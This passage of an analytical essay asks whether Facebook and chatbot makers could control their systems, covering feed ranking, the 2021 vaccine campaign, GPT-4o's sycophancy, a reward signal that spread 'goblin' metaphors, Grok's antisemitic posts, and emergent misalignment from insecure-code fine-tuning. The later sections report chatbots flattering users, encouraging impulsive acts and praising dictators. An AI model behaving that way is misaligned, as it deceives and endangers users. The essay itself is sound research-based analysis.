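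Political parties also noticed the effects of the feed change. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts are not proof, since parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity. But Facebook could easily have missed such an effect if it had tested the formula on a small group of users, because a party won't rewrite its campaign when 1 percent of its audience has a different feed, but might once everyone has it.

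### The fixes Facebook made and the ones it resisted

Facebook revised the weights several times. The table combines figures from Metz, from Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and from *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on the leaked documents.

| Interaction | Early 2018 | Later weights |
|---|---|---|
| Angry reaction | 5 | 4 later in 2018; 1.5 in 2020; 0 from September 2020 |
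| Love or sad reaction | 5 | 4 later in 2018; 1.5 in 2020; 2 from September 2020 |
| Reshare | 5 without text, 30 if significant | 1.5 in 2020 |
| Significant comment | 30 | Still far above the others in early 2020 |

Merrill and Oremus report that a staff member warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff proposed cutting the weight given to angry reactions, which one of them considered an easy fix, but the company dropped the worldwide version of the plan at the last minute. When Facebook finally set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

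The angry reaction probably gets too much of the blame. People clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at 5 points each, angry reactions added only about 3 percent as many points as likes. In the example above, setting their weight to zero lowers the political attack's score from 2,100 points to 1,600, which is still higher than the baby photo's. Most of the points come from comments. Narayanan suspects that Facebook's 2020 revision backfired because it cut the weight of reshares but left comments dominant, and divisive posts reliably attract comments. He admits that nobody outside the company can be sure.

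The formula gave a post extra points if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. Tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed a wider reduction, but Zuckerberg resisted. After meeting him, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

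Zuckerberg was therefore judging a fix to the proxy by whether it would lower the proxy. If the formula was giving points to interactions that were not meaningful, a good fix would very likely lower the total. He was making a decision as well as a mistake about measurement, so Facebook's 2021 vaccine campaign is a better case for separating inability from unwillingness.

One of Facebook's controls also failed for a simpler reason. When its software classified a post as harmful, Facebook could halve the post's score to push it down the feed. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and halving those scores still left the posts at the top.

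### Facebook's reply and the outside evidence

Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes a spokesperson who denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. The spokesperson said partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. Another spokesperson told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change" because the earlier ranking had also counted likes, comments and shares. That spokesperson added that Facebook had tested three versions on some users before launch.

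The point about history is fair, but Facebook's researchers had made a different claim, that the ranking rewarded angry and sensational posts. That could be true even if the ranking had no effect on the country's politics.

The evidence for wider political effects is weaker. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States, which found that shares of Republican posts may have doubled relative to Democratic ones by early 2019, with no similar change on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm. Meta called the finding "implausible" because the 2018 change had reduced the amount of public content in feeds.

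*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) compared Italians who used the internet to form political opinions with those who did not, before and after the change. The share of the first group who placed themselves outside the political centre rose by about 5 percentage points relative to the second. The average for the whole sample was 36 percent. Italy held an election in this period, but the result remained when the researchers excluded the months before the vote. The link to Facebook is indirect because the survey asked about the internet in general.

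Milli, Carroll and colleagues later examined more directly what engagement ranking selects. Their 2023 paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten newest from accounts the user followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

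| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 standard deviations |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So the ranking raised the proxy while giving users political tweets they wanted less, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

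Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility overall, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Users' stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, at least for a company that hopes to make politics less bitter.

The audit covered two weeks, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. It cannot show lasting effects on opinions. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking had no significant effect on users' political hostility after up to three months. That experiment changed some users' feeds but not what publishers and politicians posted, which was the part of the 2018 change the Polish party complained about.

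A platform may be able to improve its feed without giving up much. Northwestern (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one that ranked toxic posts and extremely frequent posters lower. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

### Would a formula that everyone understood have failed too?

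James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. His account supports Korinek less than it appears to, because the neural network, the opaque part of the system, does not seem to have caused the failure. The network predicted who would comment, but people chose to make a comment worth 30 likes, to ignore what the comment said, and to set no limit on the scores. Anyone at Facebook with access to the formula could see these choices.

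The political attack ranked above the baby photo in a calculation that uses only multiplication and addition. A feed that ranked posts by counting points would have had the same flaw, and publishers could have exploited it more easily because they could see the counts.

Germano and colleagues studied a formula of this kind. In their model, a news item's popularity rises by 1 with each click and by a further η when the reader also likes or shares it. More popular items rank higher. Readers tend to click on items near the top and on items that suit their views. They like or share only what is close to their own opinion, and people with extreme opinions do so more readily. Raising η then increases engagement, but it also moves extreme items up the ranking and leaves readers with less accurate information.

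The result reverses if people with moderate and extreme opinions are equally ready to like and share. Most readers in the model hold views near the truth, so their likes push accurate items up, and a higher η reduces both misinformation and polarisation. The formula is the same in both cases, so an engineer could understand it fully and still not know whether raising η would do good or harm, because that depends on which readers like and share.

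Facebook could have lost control of this goal even if its network had been completely transparent. It didn't know enough about how people would respond, and it could have learned more by testing longer or by asking publishers what they would do.

The network's skill did matter, because better predictions made the feed follow the flawed weights more closely. Suppose a user has a 3 percent chance of commenting on the political attack and a 0.5 percent chance of commenting on the baby photo. A crude model that puts both chances at 1 percent adds 0.3 points to each post and leaves their order unchanged. An accurate model adds 0.9 points to the attack and 0.15 to the photo.

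An opaque ranking system would have made it harder for Facebook to repair the feed than to detect the problem. Its staff used surveys and counts of reactions to trace much of the trouble to particular weights, which the company could then change. If Facebook had instead trained a single network to choose whatever order of posts brought people back most often, the same surveys might have shown that the feed was getting angrier, but there would have been no weight on angry reactions to set to zero.

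## Unable or unwilling: Facebook's 2021 vaccine campaign

Zuckerberg resisted some fixes to the 2018 formula because they threatened a number he cared about, so those episodes are weak evidence of what he could do. In March 2021, he announced a vaccination goal that Facebook's own pages then seemed to work against. In *How Facebook Hobbled Mark Zuckerberg’s Bid to Get America Vaccinated*, part of the Wall Street Journal's series on the leaked documents, Schechner, Horwitz and Glazer concluded that he "couldn't steer the platform as he wanted". The campaign is the only Facebook case that Korinek cites as a failure of direct control, in which a system does not do what its own company wants.

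### The goal

Facebook (2021) said it aimed to help bring "50 million people one step closer to getting vaccinated" against COVID-19. It offered a tool for finding vaccination sites, helped governments register people through WhatsApp, and began adding labels with information from the World Health Organization (WHO) to posts about vaccines. It was already showing fewer people the posts of users who repeatedly shared debunked claims. It had widened its list of banned claims in February and removed another 2 million items from Facebook and Instagram.

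This goal is too vague to use as a test of control. Someone who looks up a clinic is one step closer to vaccination, and so perhaps is someone who reads a label. Vaccination also depends on what people do outside the feed. The leaked memos suggest a narrower goal, to keep people from seeing a mass of hostile comments under posts promoting vaccines. AI only partly determines whether that goal is met, because Facebook's systems choose which posts people see and can move comments up or down, but users write the comments.

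### How hostile the comments were

Facebook's staff made at least three estimates in early 2021, each of something different. The Week's *Facebook reportedly found 41 percent of comments on vaccine posts* gives the first. The second comes from an Associated Press investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *As anti-vaccine comments began proliferating, Facebook froze*, and the third from Schechner and colleagues.

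| Estimate | What it counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | Comments on English-language vaccine posts that "risked discouraging vaccinations" | Initial testing, weeks before the announcement |
| Up to 60% | Comments on vaccine posts that opposed vaccines or were reluctant | Company research in February |
| About two thirds | English-language comments with Covid-related and vaccine-related phrases that were "anti-vax" | One researcher's reading of 110 random comments |

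The last estimate has a wide margin of error. For a share p in a random sample of n comments, the 95 percent range is about

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at two thirds and n at 110, the range runs from about 58 to 75 percent. This accounts only for sampling error. Another reader might have classed some of the comments differently, and the choice of search phrases also affects the result. A search for vaccine-related words would miss both a happy "Got mine yesterday!" and a reply to a post by Unicef, the UN children's agency, that read "Posts like this make me very wary. No thanks."

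A Facebook spokesman, Aaron Simpson, told the Journal that the research was preliminary and overstated the amount of misleading content. He had a point, because the comments ranged from personal objections to conspiracy theories, and a comment can put people off a vaccine without misleading them. But the researchers also worried that readers would think opposition was more common than it was. The memo about the 110 comments cited a poll that put anti-vaccine sentiment in the United States at roughly 27 percent, 40 points lower than in the comments. A gap that large can arise without fake accounts, since two thirds of the comments will be hostile if 27 people in 100 oppose vaccines and each writes between five and six times as many comments as a supporter.

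In 2018 and 2019, Facebook's researchers described comments as an important source of misinformation, even on harmless-looking articles. Yet by the time the vaccines arrived, employees admitted that they had "no idea" how bad the comments on vaccine posts were.

### Why Facebook struggled

A small number of very active people, whom Facebook's researchers called "big whales", produced much of the hostile material. Among nearly 150,000 people who had posted in groups that Facebook later disabled for Covid misinformation, 5 percent wrote half of the posts, and about 1,400 users invited half of the new members. The Associated Press report, also published as WHYY's *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users*, describes a study of the communities where distrust of vaccines was highest. In those communities, 111 accounts, or 0.016 percent, drew half of the views of anti-vaccine content.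 The percentage implies a total of about 700,000 accounts, so the finding doesn't cover all of Facebook.

Some of these users were organised. One memo described "anti-vaccine commenters that swarm" the pages of health organisations. Facebook's ranking may well have helped the commenters, because a large number of comments could push a Unicef post, and the hostile comments beneath it, into more people's feeds.

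This concentration should have made the problem easier to solve, since a few thousand accounts are easier to deal with than a hundred million. Facebook's detection software was a bigger obstacle. Its systems for finding vaccine posts to remove or demote were not built to work on comments. By late February, two data scientists had improvised a rough scan for vaccine hesitancy, which appeared twice as common in comments as in posts. They rated the company's ability to detect it as "bad in English, and basically non-existent elsewhere." The software also made mistakes with posts. Mother Jones' *Facebook’s Own Research Confirms It Is a Hotbed of Vaccine Denial* reports that one viral post called vaccine recipients part of an experiment, and Facebook's systems failed to act on it because they mistook its English for Romanian. According to the Journal, people viewed that post three million times.

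Better software would not have been enough, because much of the discouraging material broke no rule. Internal documents from March 2021, quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2021), warned that "harm from non-violating content may be substantial". A 2024 study described in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* estimated that factual but vaccine-sceptical content on Facebook did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as the misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged. The flagged misinformation had more effect on each person who saw it, but far fewer people saw it. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, over 50 million Facebook users viewed a single Chicago Tribune story about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, more than six times the views of all the flagged content combined.

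That story was a true report from a major newspaper, so even a perfect detector of falsehoods would not have flagged it. Facebook could still have suppressed it, but Zuckerberg did not want to restrict speech that much. PolitiFact reported that he told a House hearing on March 25 that people often say things that are unverifiable but "speak to their lived experiences". He thought Facebook had to be careful about restricting such statements. That view is defensible, and following it was his choice. Facebook's failure to read comments in other languages was not a choice in the same sense, at least not by 2021.

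### What Facebook could have done sooner

By the end of March 2021, researchers at Facebook had tested one remedy. They chose vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of popularity for more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. Those users saw nearly 12 percent less content with debunked claims and 8 percent more content from health authorities such as the WHO. WHYY reports that their negative interactions also fell by 7 percent.

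One employee asked, "Is there any reason we wouldn't do this?" Facebook shelved some of the suggestions and waited until April to adopt many of the others. It said it had needed time to consider and implement them. A month would usually be quick for a change to a system with billions of users. But in March only 10 percent of Americans had received a first dose, and a third were thinking of refusing, so people were deciding during that month whether to get vaccinated.

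The experiment shows that Facebook could reduce the number of debunked claims people saw, but not that it could reduce it by much. Someone who would have seen 100 posts with debunked claims still saw about 88. The method wasn't new, since an earlier change to the ranking of health content had cut views of misinformation by 6.7 to 9.9 percent, according to a June 2020 memo. Neither change dealt with comments.

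On March 2, an employee responded with interest to a proposal to remove all comments from vaccine posts until the software could find the hostile ones. Facebook did not act on it. This is the most telling episode in the case because the proposal did not depend on the missing software. Facebook only had to recognise vaccine posts, and two weeks later it announced that it would label all of them. The labels would have missed some posts, as the Romanian error shows, but so would any other measure. Closing comments would also have silenced supporters and people with honest questions. Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, believes that Facebook refused because comments bring engagement and engagement brings revenue. The documents make this plausible, but they don't establish Facebook's motive.

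Facebook then took a series of smaller steps. In late March, it let users turn off comments on their own public posts, so health organisations could do for themselves what Facebook had declined to do for them. By early April, it had limited each person to 13 comments an hour on posts from authoritative health sources, down from 300. In early May, it introduced "break the glass" measures, under which staff reviewed sensationalist or discouraging posts and the system then demoted them by 50 percent.

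Emails published in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024) give some idea of how Facebook chose that number. The committee's Republican staff wrote the report to show that the Biden White House had coerced technology companies. Its interpretation is partisan, but the emails are useful. In April 2021, the White House objected to a humorous meme that likened the vaccines to asbestos and was third on a list of that week's top vaccine posts in the United States. Facebook's staff wrote that they had failed to catch and demote the meme, but that they should not remove it, since it was satirical and "arguably true". They drafted a memo offering Zuckerberg three options, which were to keep the existing plan of a 25 percent demotion, increase the demotion to 50 or even 80 percent, or choose removal.

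Facebook found more ways to restrict content when the pressure increased. On August 2, after President Biden had accused social media companies of "killing people", leadership wanted "additional policy levers we can pull to be more aggressive", according to an internal email. Within three weeks, Facebook told the Surgeon General about new restrictions. In a 2024 letter to Congress, quoted in Attenborough's *How Zuckerberg censored Covid on Facebook* (2024), Zuckerberg said that officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook and that it "made some choices" it would not make today. Since he now thinks Facebook restricted too much, it hardly lacked ways to restrict content.

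### When Facebook acted and engagement did not fall

The best evidence that Facebook was unable rather than unwilling to reach part of its goal comes from outside the company. In *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. Facebook began a series of removals in November 2020. The researchers used data from the year before to project what would have happened without the removals, and compared this with what happened up to February 2022.

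| Anti-vaccine venues | Posts, compared with the projection | Likes, shares, comments and other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 51% fewer | No significant change |
| Groups | 68% fewer | 33% more |

If these estimates are right, each surviving post in a group drew about four times as much engagement as expected. Broniatowski and colleagues attribute this to Facebook's design. Anti-vaccine pages linked to one another, so their followers could still find the pages that remained. Some pages and groups posted the same link within seconds of each other, so when Facebook removed one copy, others stayed up. The data best matched a simulation in which removals sent people to the remaining pages and groups without reducing their interest.

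These results are uncertain. For pages, the plausible change in engagement ranges from a 72 percent fall to a 90 percent rise, so the study could have missed a large success. The rise in groups was not significantly different from the change in pro-vaccine groups. The projection is also based on a year when hardly anyone could get a Covid vaccine. Interest was bound to grow once people could, and engagement might have risen much further if Facebook had removed nothing. The study covers only public pages and groups, so it offers no evidence about the comments under Unicef's posts.

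### Facebook's answer

Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, replied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the Journal had ignored "the most important fact", which was that vaccine hesitancy among Facebook's American users had fallen by about half since January. He added that some of the researchers' ideas had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits, and that health organisations kept posting because they had measured the posts' effects and found that they worked.

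Accounts conflict on that last point. According to documents the Associated Press found, Unicef and the WHO had refused to use free advertising because of the comments. Unicef told the Journal that it had kept using its advertising credits because surveys showed that its campaigns were raising confidence in vaccines. Both accounts may be true, but of different months. One Unicef employee wondered how much more successful the campaigns might have been without the hostile comments, which Clegg's reply does not address.

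The fall in hesitancy seems to be real, but it does not show what effect Facebook had. Many people had told pollsters that they were waiting to see whether the vaccines were safe, and by summer they had seen millions of others take them. Suppose hesitancy among users fell by half, from 30 to 15 percent. With that same fall, Facebook made things worse if hesitancy would have dropped to 12 percent without the hostile comments, and helped if it would have dropped only to 18 percent without the company's campaign.

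The figure's source adds some uncertainty. It appears to be a survey that Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook's support, which was also the basis for the company's claim that 85 percent of its American users had accepted or wanted a vaccine. *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* explains that Facebook invited a random sample of users each day and calculated weights to make the answers more representative, but did not receive the answers. This separation protects the survey from tampering, and its roughly 40,000 daily participants protect it from small-sample error. The results could still be skewed if people who click on an invitation differ from those who ignore it.

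One analysis of these data, *COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy January-May 2021 among 18–64 year old US adults*, found that vaccinated people were over-represented and that the survey therefore probably underestimated hesitancy. The analysis could not control for the effect of seeing vaccine content on Facebook, which is the effect in dispute. Samples recruited through Facebook, as this one was, can be very unrepresentative. In Ukraine, 68 percent of people recruited through Facebook advertisements said they were vaccinated, when the national figure was about 30 percent, according to *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage*. The American survey was weighted and probably much closer to the truth, and a constant bias would affect the measured trend in hesitancy less than the measured level.

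An average can also hide differences between the people most exposed and everyone else. *Media use and vaccine resistance* reports an American poll in which regular Facebook users were about as willing to be vaccinated as everyone else, at 70 percent. Among those who regularly used Facebook and none of the other news sources listed, only 53 percent were willing and 32 percent refused. This doesn't prove harm either, because people who get their news only from Facebook may distrust doctors for other reasons. Facebook could have come much closer to an answer by hiding the comments on vaccine posts from a random group of users and later asking both that group and a comparison group whether they had been vaccinated.

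### A test for inability

Every maker accused of causing harm has a reason to say that it tried and failed. Four questions help to check whether it could have done better:

1. Was there a lever that would bring the output closer to the goal?
2. Did the maker know of it in time?
3. Was the cost acceptable?
4. Did the output move when the maker pulled the lever?

If the maker had no way to change the output, or tried one that had no effect, it was unable to reach the goal. If it had a way but didn't know about it, it also lacked control, though it could gain control by learning more. If it knew of an effective and affordable way and didn't use it, it was unwilling.

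The question about cost is the hardest, because an unwilling maker can call any downside unacceptable. A company that rejects a remedy to protect its revenue is choosing between its goals. It is different if the remedy would defeat the goal itself, for instance by removing so many honest questions about vaccines that people trusted the vaccines less. If the maker adopts the rejected remedy a month later, with no new technology, the downside was probably acceptable all along, although the maker may have changed its mind about how much the goal mattered.

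| Lever | Known by | Cost | Did the output move? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking vaccine posts by trustworthiness | March 2021 at the latest | Bearable, since Facebook adopted much of it in April | Yes, modestly, in the test | Able, but slow |
| Closing comments on vaccine posts | Early March | Lost support, questions and engagement | Never tried, but almost certain to work | Unwilling |
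| Limiting comments per person | Early April | Low | No published result | Able to act, effect unknown |
| Demoting discouraging posts by half | April | Some legitimate opinion demoted | No published result | Able to act, effect unknown |
| Finding hostile comments by software | February | Years of earlier investment | Poorly in English, hardly at all elsewhere | Unable at the time |
| Removing anti-vaccine pages and posts | Late 2020 | Some speech, including pro-vaccine posts | Fewer posts, no clear fall in engagement | Possibly unable |

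Outsiders can fill in this table only because an employee leaked some documents and Congress obtained others. Nobody could have known from the feed alone that the proposal to close comments existed.

### How far the case supports Korinek

The Journal's line about steering is accurate if we give full weight to the words "as he wanted". Zuckerberg wanted to promote vaccines while leaving comments open and letting people voice doubts, and Facebook couldn't do all of that at once. It could have come closer to the vaccine goal by giving up some of the others. The Journal also reported that Facebook's leaders discussed at a September 2021 meeting whether the company had grown too big to manage all its content. A person familiar with the discussion described the mood of some leaders as "we can't control the machine". Facebook disputed that account, and the remark applies better to the company's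 size than to this campaign.

The software that mattered most was far worse than a person at its job, so Korinek's explanation, that superhuman systems become too complex to follow, fits the case poorly. One employee reading 110 comments could judge what Facebook's systems could not, and the staff easily recognised bad output. The ranking network may have been opaque, but nothing in the documents suggests that a better explanation of it would have helped. The users were harder to manage, because they wanted the material and could find it in other ways.

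So the case supports a narrow version of his conclusion. For at least the first months of 2021, Facebook could not reliably find hostile comments on vaccine posts, and it may have been unable to reduce engagement with anti-vaccine pages at all. But it chose to delay changing the ranking and to keep comments open. Its inability was worst in languages other than English, where it had almost no way to count hostile comments and so could not have known whether any of its measures were working.

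## Chatbots that drifted from what their makers wanted

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI retrained their chatbots' models and rewrote their system prompts, but still got output they had not wanted. Controlling a chatbot would seem much easier than controlling the comments that hurt Facebook's vaccine campaign, because the maker can change the model that writes every answer. Facebook's users wrote those comments, and the company could only rank, limit or remove them.

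### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company wanted the model's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks", according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data.

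Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If either change alone moves a fifth of the total weight from the main signal to users' ratings, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem. With both changes, two fifths of the weight moves, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

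OpenAI tested the combined update, and it did well both on the standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that these users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. The company had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, a proxy for helpfulness, and then took users' approval as evidence that the training had worked.

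In a check independent of the ratings, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the new version and found it too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. Employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. According to OpenAI, however, some testers said only that the model "felt" slightly off, and nobody formally flagged flattery. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for flattery, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

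OpenAI began rolling out a new version of the model behind ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring an older version on Monday, which took about a day.

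Restoring the older version removed the worst of the flattery less than a week after launch, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. In March he had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI could have gone further back, but it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

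OpenAI's goals also changed. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with people. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

### A reward for goblins

A less harmful case is much better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, used more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

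ChatGPT users could choose between personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI trained the model to follow this prompt well, using a reward signal for nerdy style. Nobody realised that the signal also rewarded mentions of creatures. Staff later compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2 percent of the datasets, the signal tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

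The first clear sign came in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" turned out to have risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not seem alarming at the time. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where the goblins were. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Dividing mentions by responses for Nerdy and for everything else gives

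(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Responses from the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI had trained to be playful, mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI also tracked the habit during training, and as mentions rose with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The ratio shows where the habit is strongest, but not whether it is spreading. If Nerdy responses go from 80 mentions per thousand to 160 while the others go from about 1 to about 2, the ratio is still about 78, but users who never chose Nerdy see twice as many goblins.

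OpenAI had given the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It says the habit spread because some of the model's answers became training examples for later models, which made those models more likely to use creature metaphors in general. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also turned up other creature tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

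OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. It launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to give its programming tool, Codex, a written instruction not to mention goblins.

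### Grok's politics

Grok, xAI's chatbot, also answers questions publicly on X. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Musk describes its goals as "political neutrality" and being "maximally truth-seeking", but he repeatedly complained that its answers were too "woke". xAI mostly responded by editing the system prompt, which is quick and cheap.

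A single Grok answer was easy to change. Grok had said that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk disliked this answer and promised to "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's.

The New York Times tested the broader effect of the edits by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. As quoted by FlowingData (2025), the Times found that by July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A version of Grok for businesses, without the political instructions,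 gave much more neutral answers, so the prompt clearly had a large effect. If Musk wanted to move Grok to the right, the updates had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions.

On X, xAI's chatbot Grok handled users' posts and searched the web. In early July 2025, xAI added an instruction that Grok should be willing to make "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok then produced antisemitic posts, praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and called itself "MechaHitler". Users noticed at once because the posts were public. xAI apologised and removed the instruction about political incorrectness, but restored it on July 15.

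The same day, xAI explained two faults in the new Grok 4, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. When users asked what it thought, it searched for the opinions of Musk or xAI and followed those. In both cases, Grok answered in a plausible way that nobody at xAI seems to have anticipated. xAI told Grok in its system prompt to rely on its own analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity.

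In two earlier incidents, Grok followed its instructions, but xAI had lost control of the staff who edited them, so retraining the model would not have prevented either incident. In May, an employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the system prompt without permission, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI removed the warning. In February, a change to the prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed that change on a former OpenAI employee who had not absorbed xAI's culture.

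### Moving the average and confining the change

OpenAI made ChatGPT more likeable and its Nerdy personality more playful, and xAI made Grok more conservative on most of the questions. Both companies could move their chatbots' output in a chosen direction (average control), but they couldn't confine the change to the answers where they wanted it (confined control). Average control is enough only when the maker doesn't mind what else changes.

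The Grok figures show how misleading an average can be. Of the 41 answers, more than half (at least 21) moved to the right and a third (about 14) moved to the left. If they had all moved by the same amount, the average would have shifted to the right, and a company that watched only the average would have concluded that its prompt was working.

It is hard to confine a trained behavior to one personality because a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers. A company that ranks local news can give each town its own weight, but training a language model to be more playful in its Nerdy personality also changes the parameters that produce its other answers. Whether those answers change noticeably depends on what the model learned before, and nobody can tell this from the training data. A system prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, and the maker can use it in only some conversations,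 but it can influence any answer in those conversations.

None of the three cases was a controlled experiment. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version of GPT-4o retrained without the thumbs-up signal, so its explanation for the flattery is plausible but unproven. The best evidence on how far a change spreads to the rest of a model's behavior comes from studies in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave at one task.

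### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers counted coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment as misaligned. These made up 20 percent of the answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of the answers to a broader set of 48. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, though the broader set was also chosen to bring out such behaviour.

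Results from two control groups suggested that insecure code alone did not cause the change. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model had learned something about the intentions behind the code.

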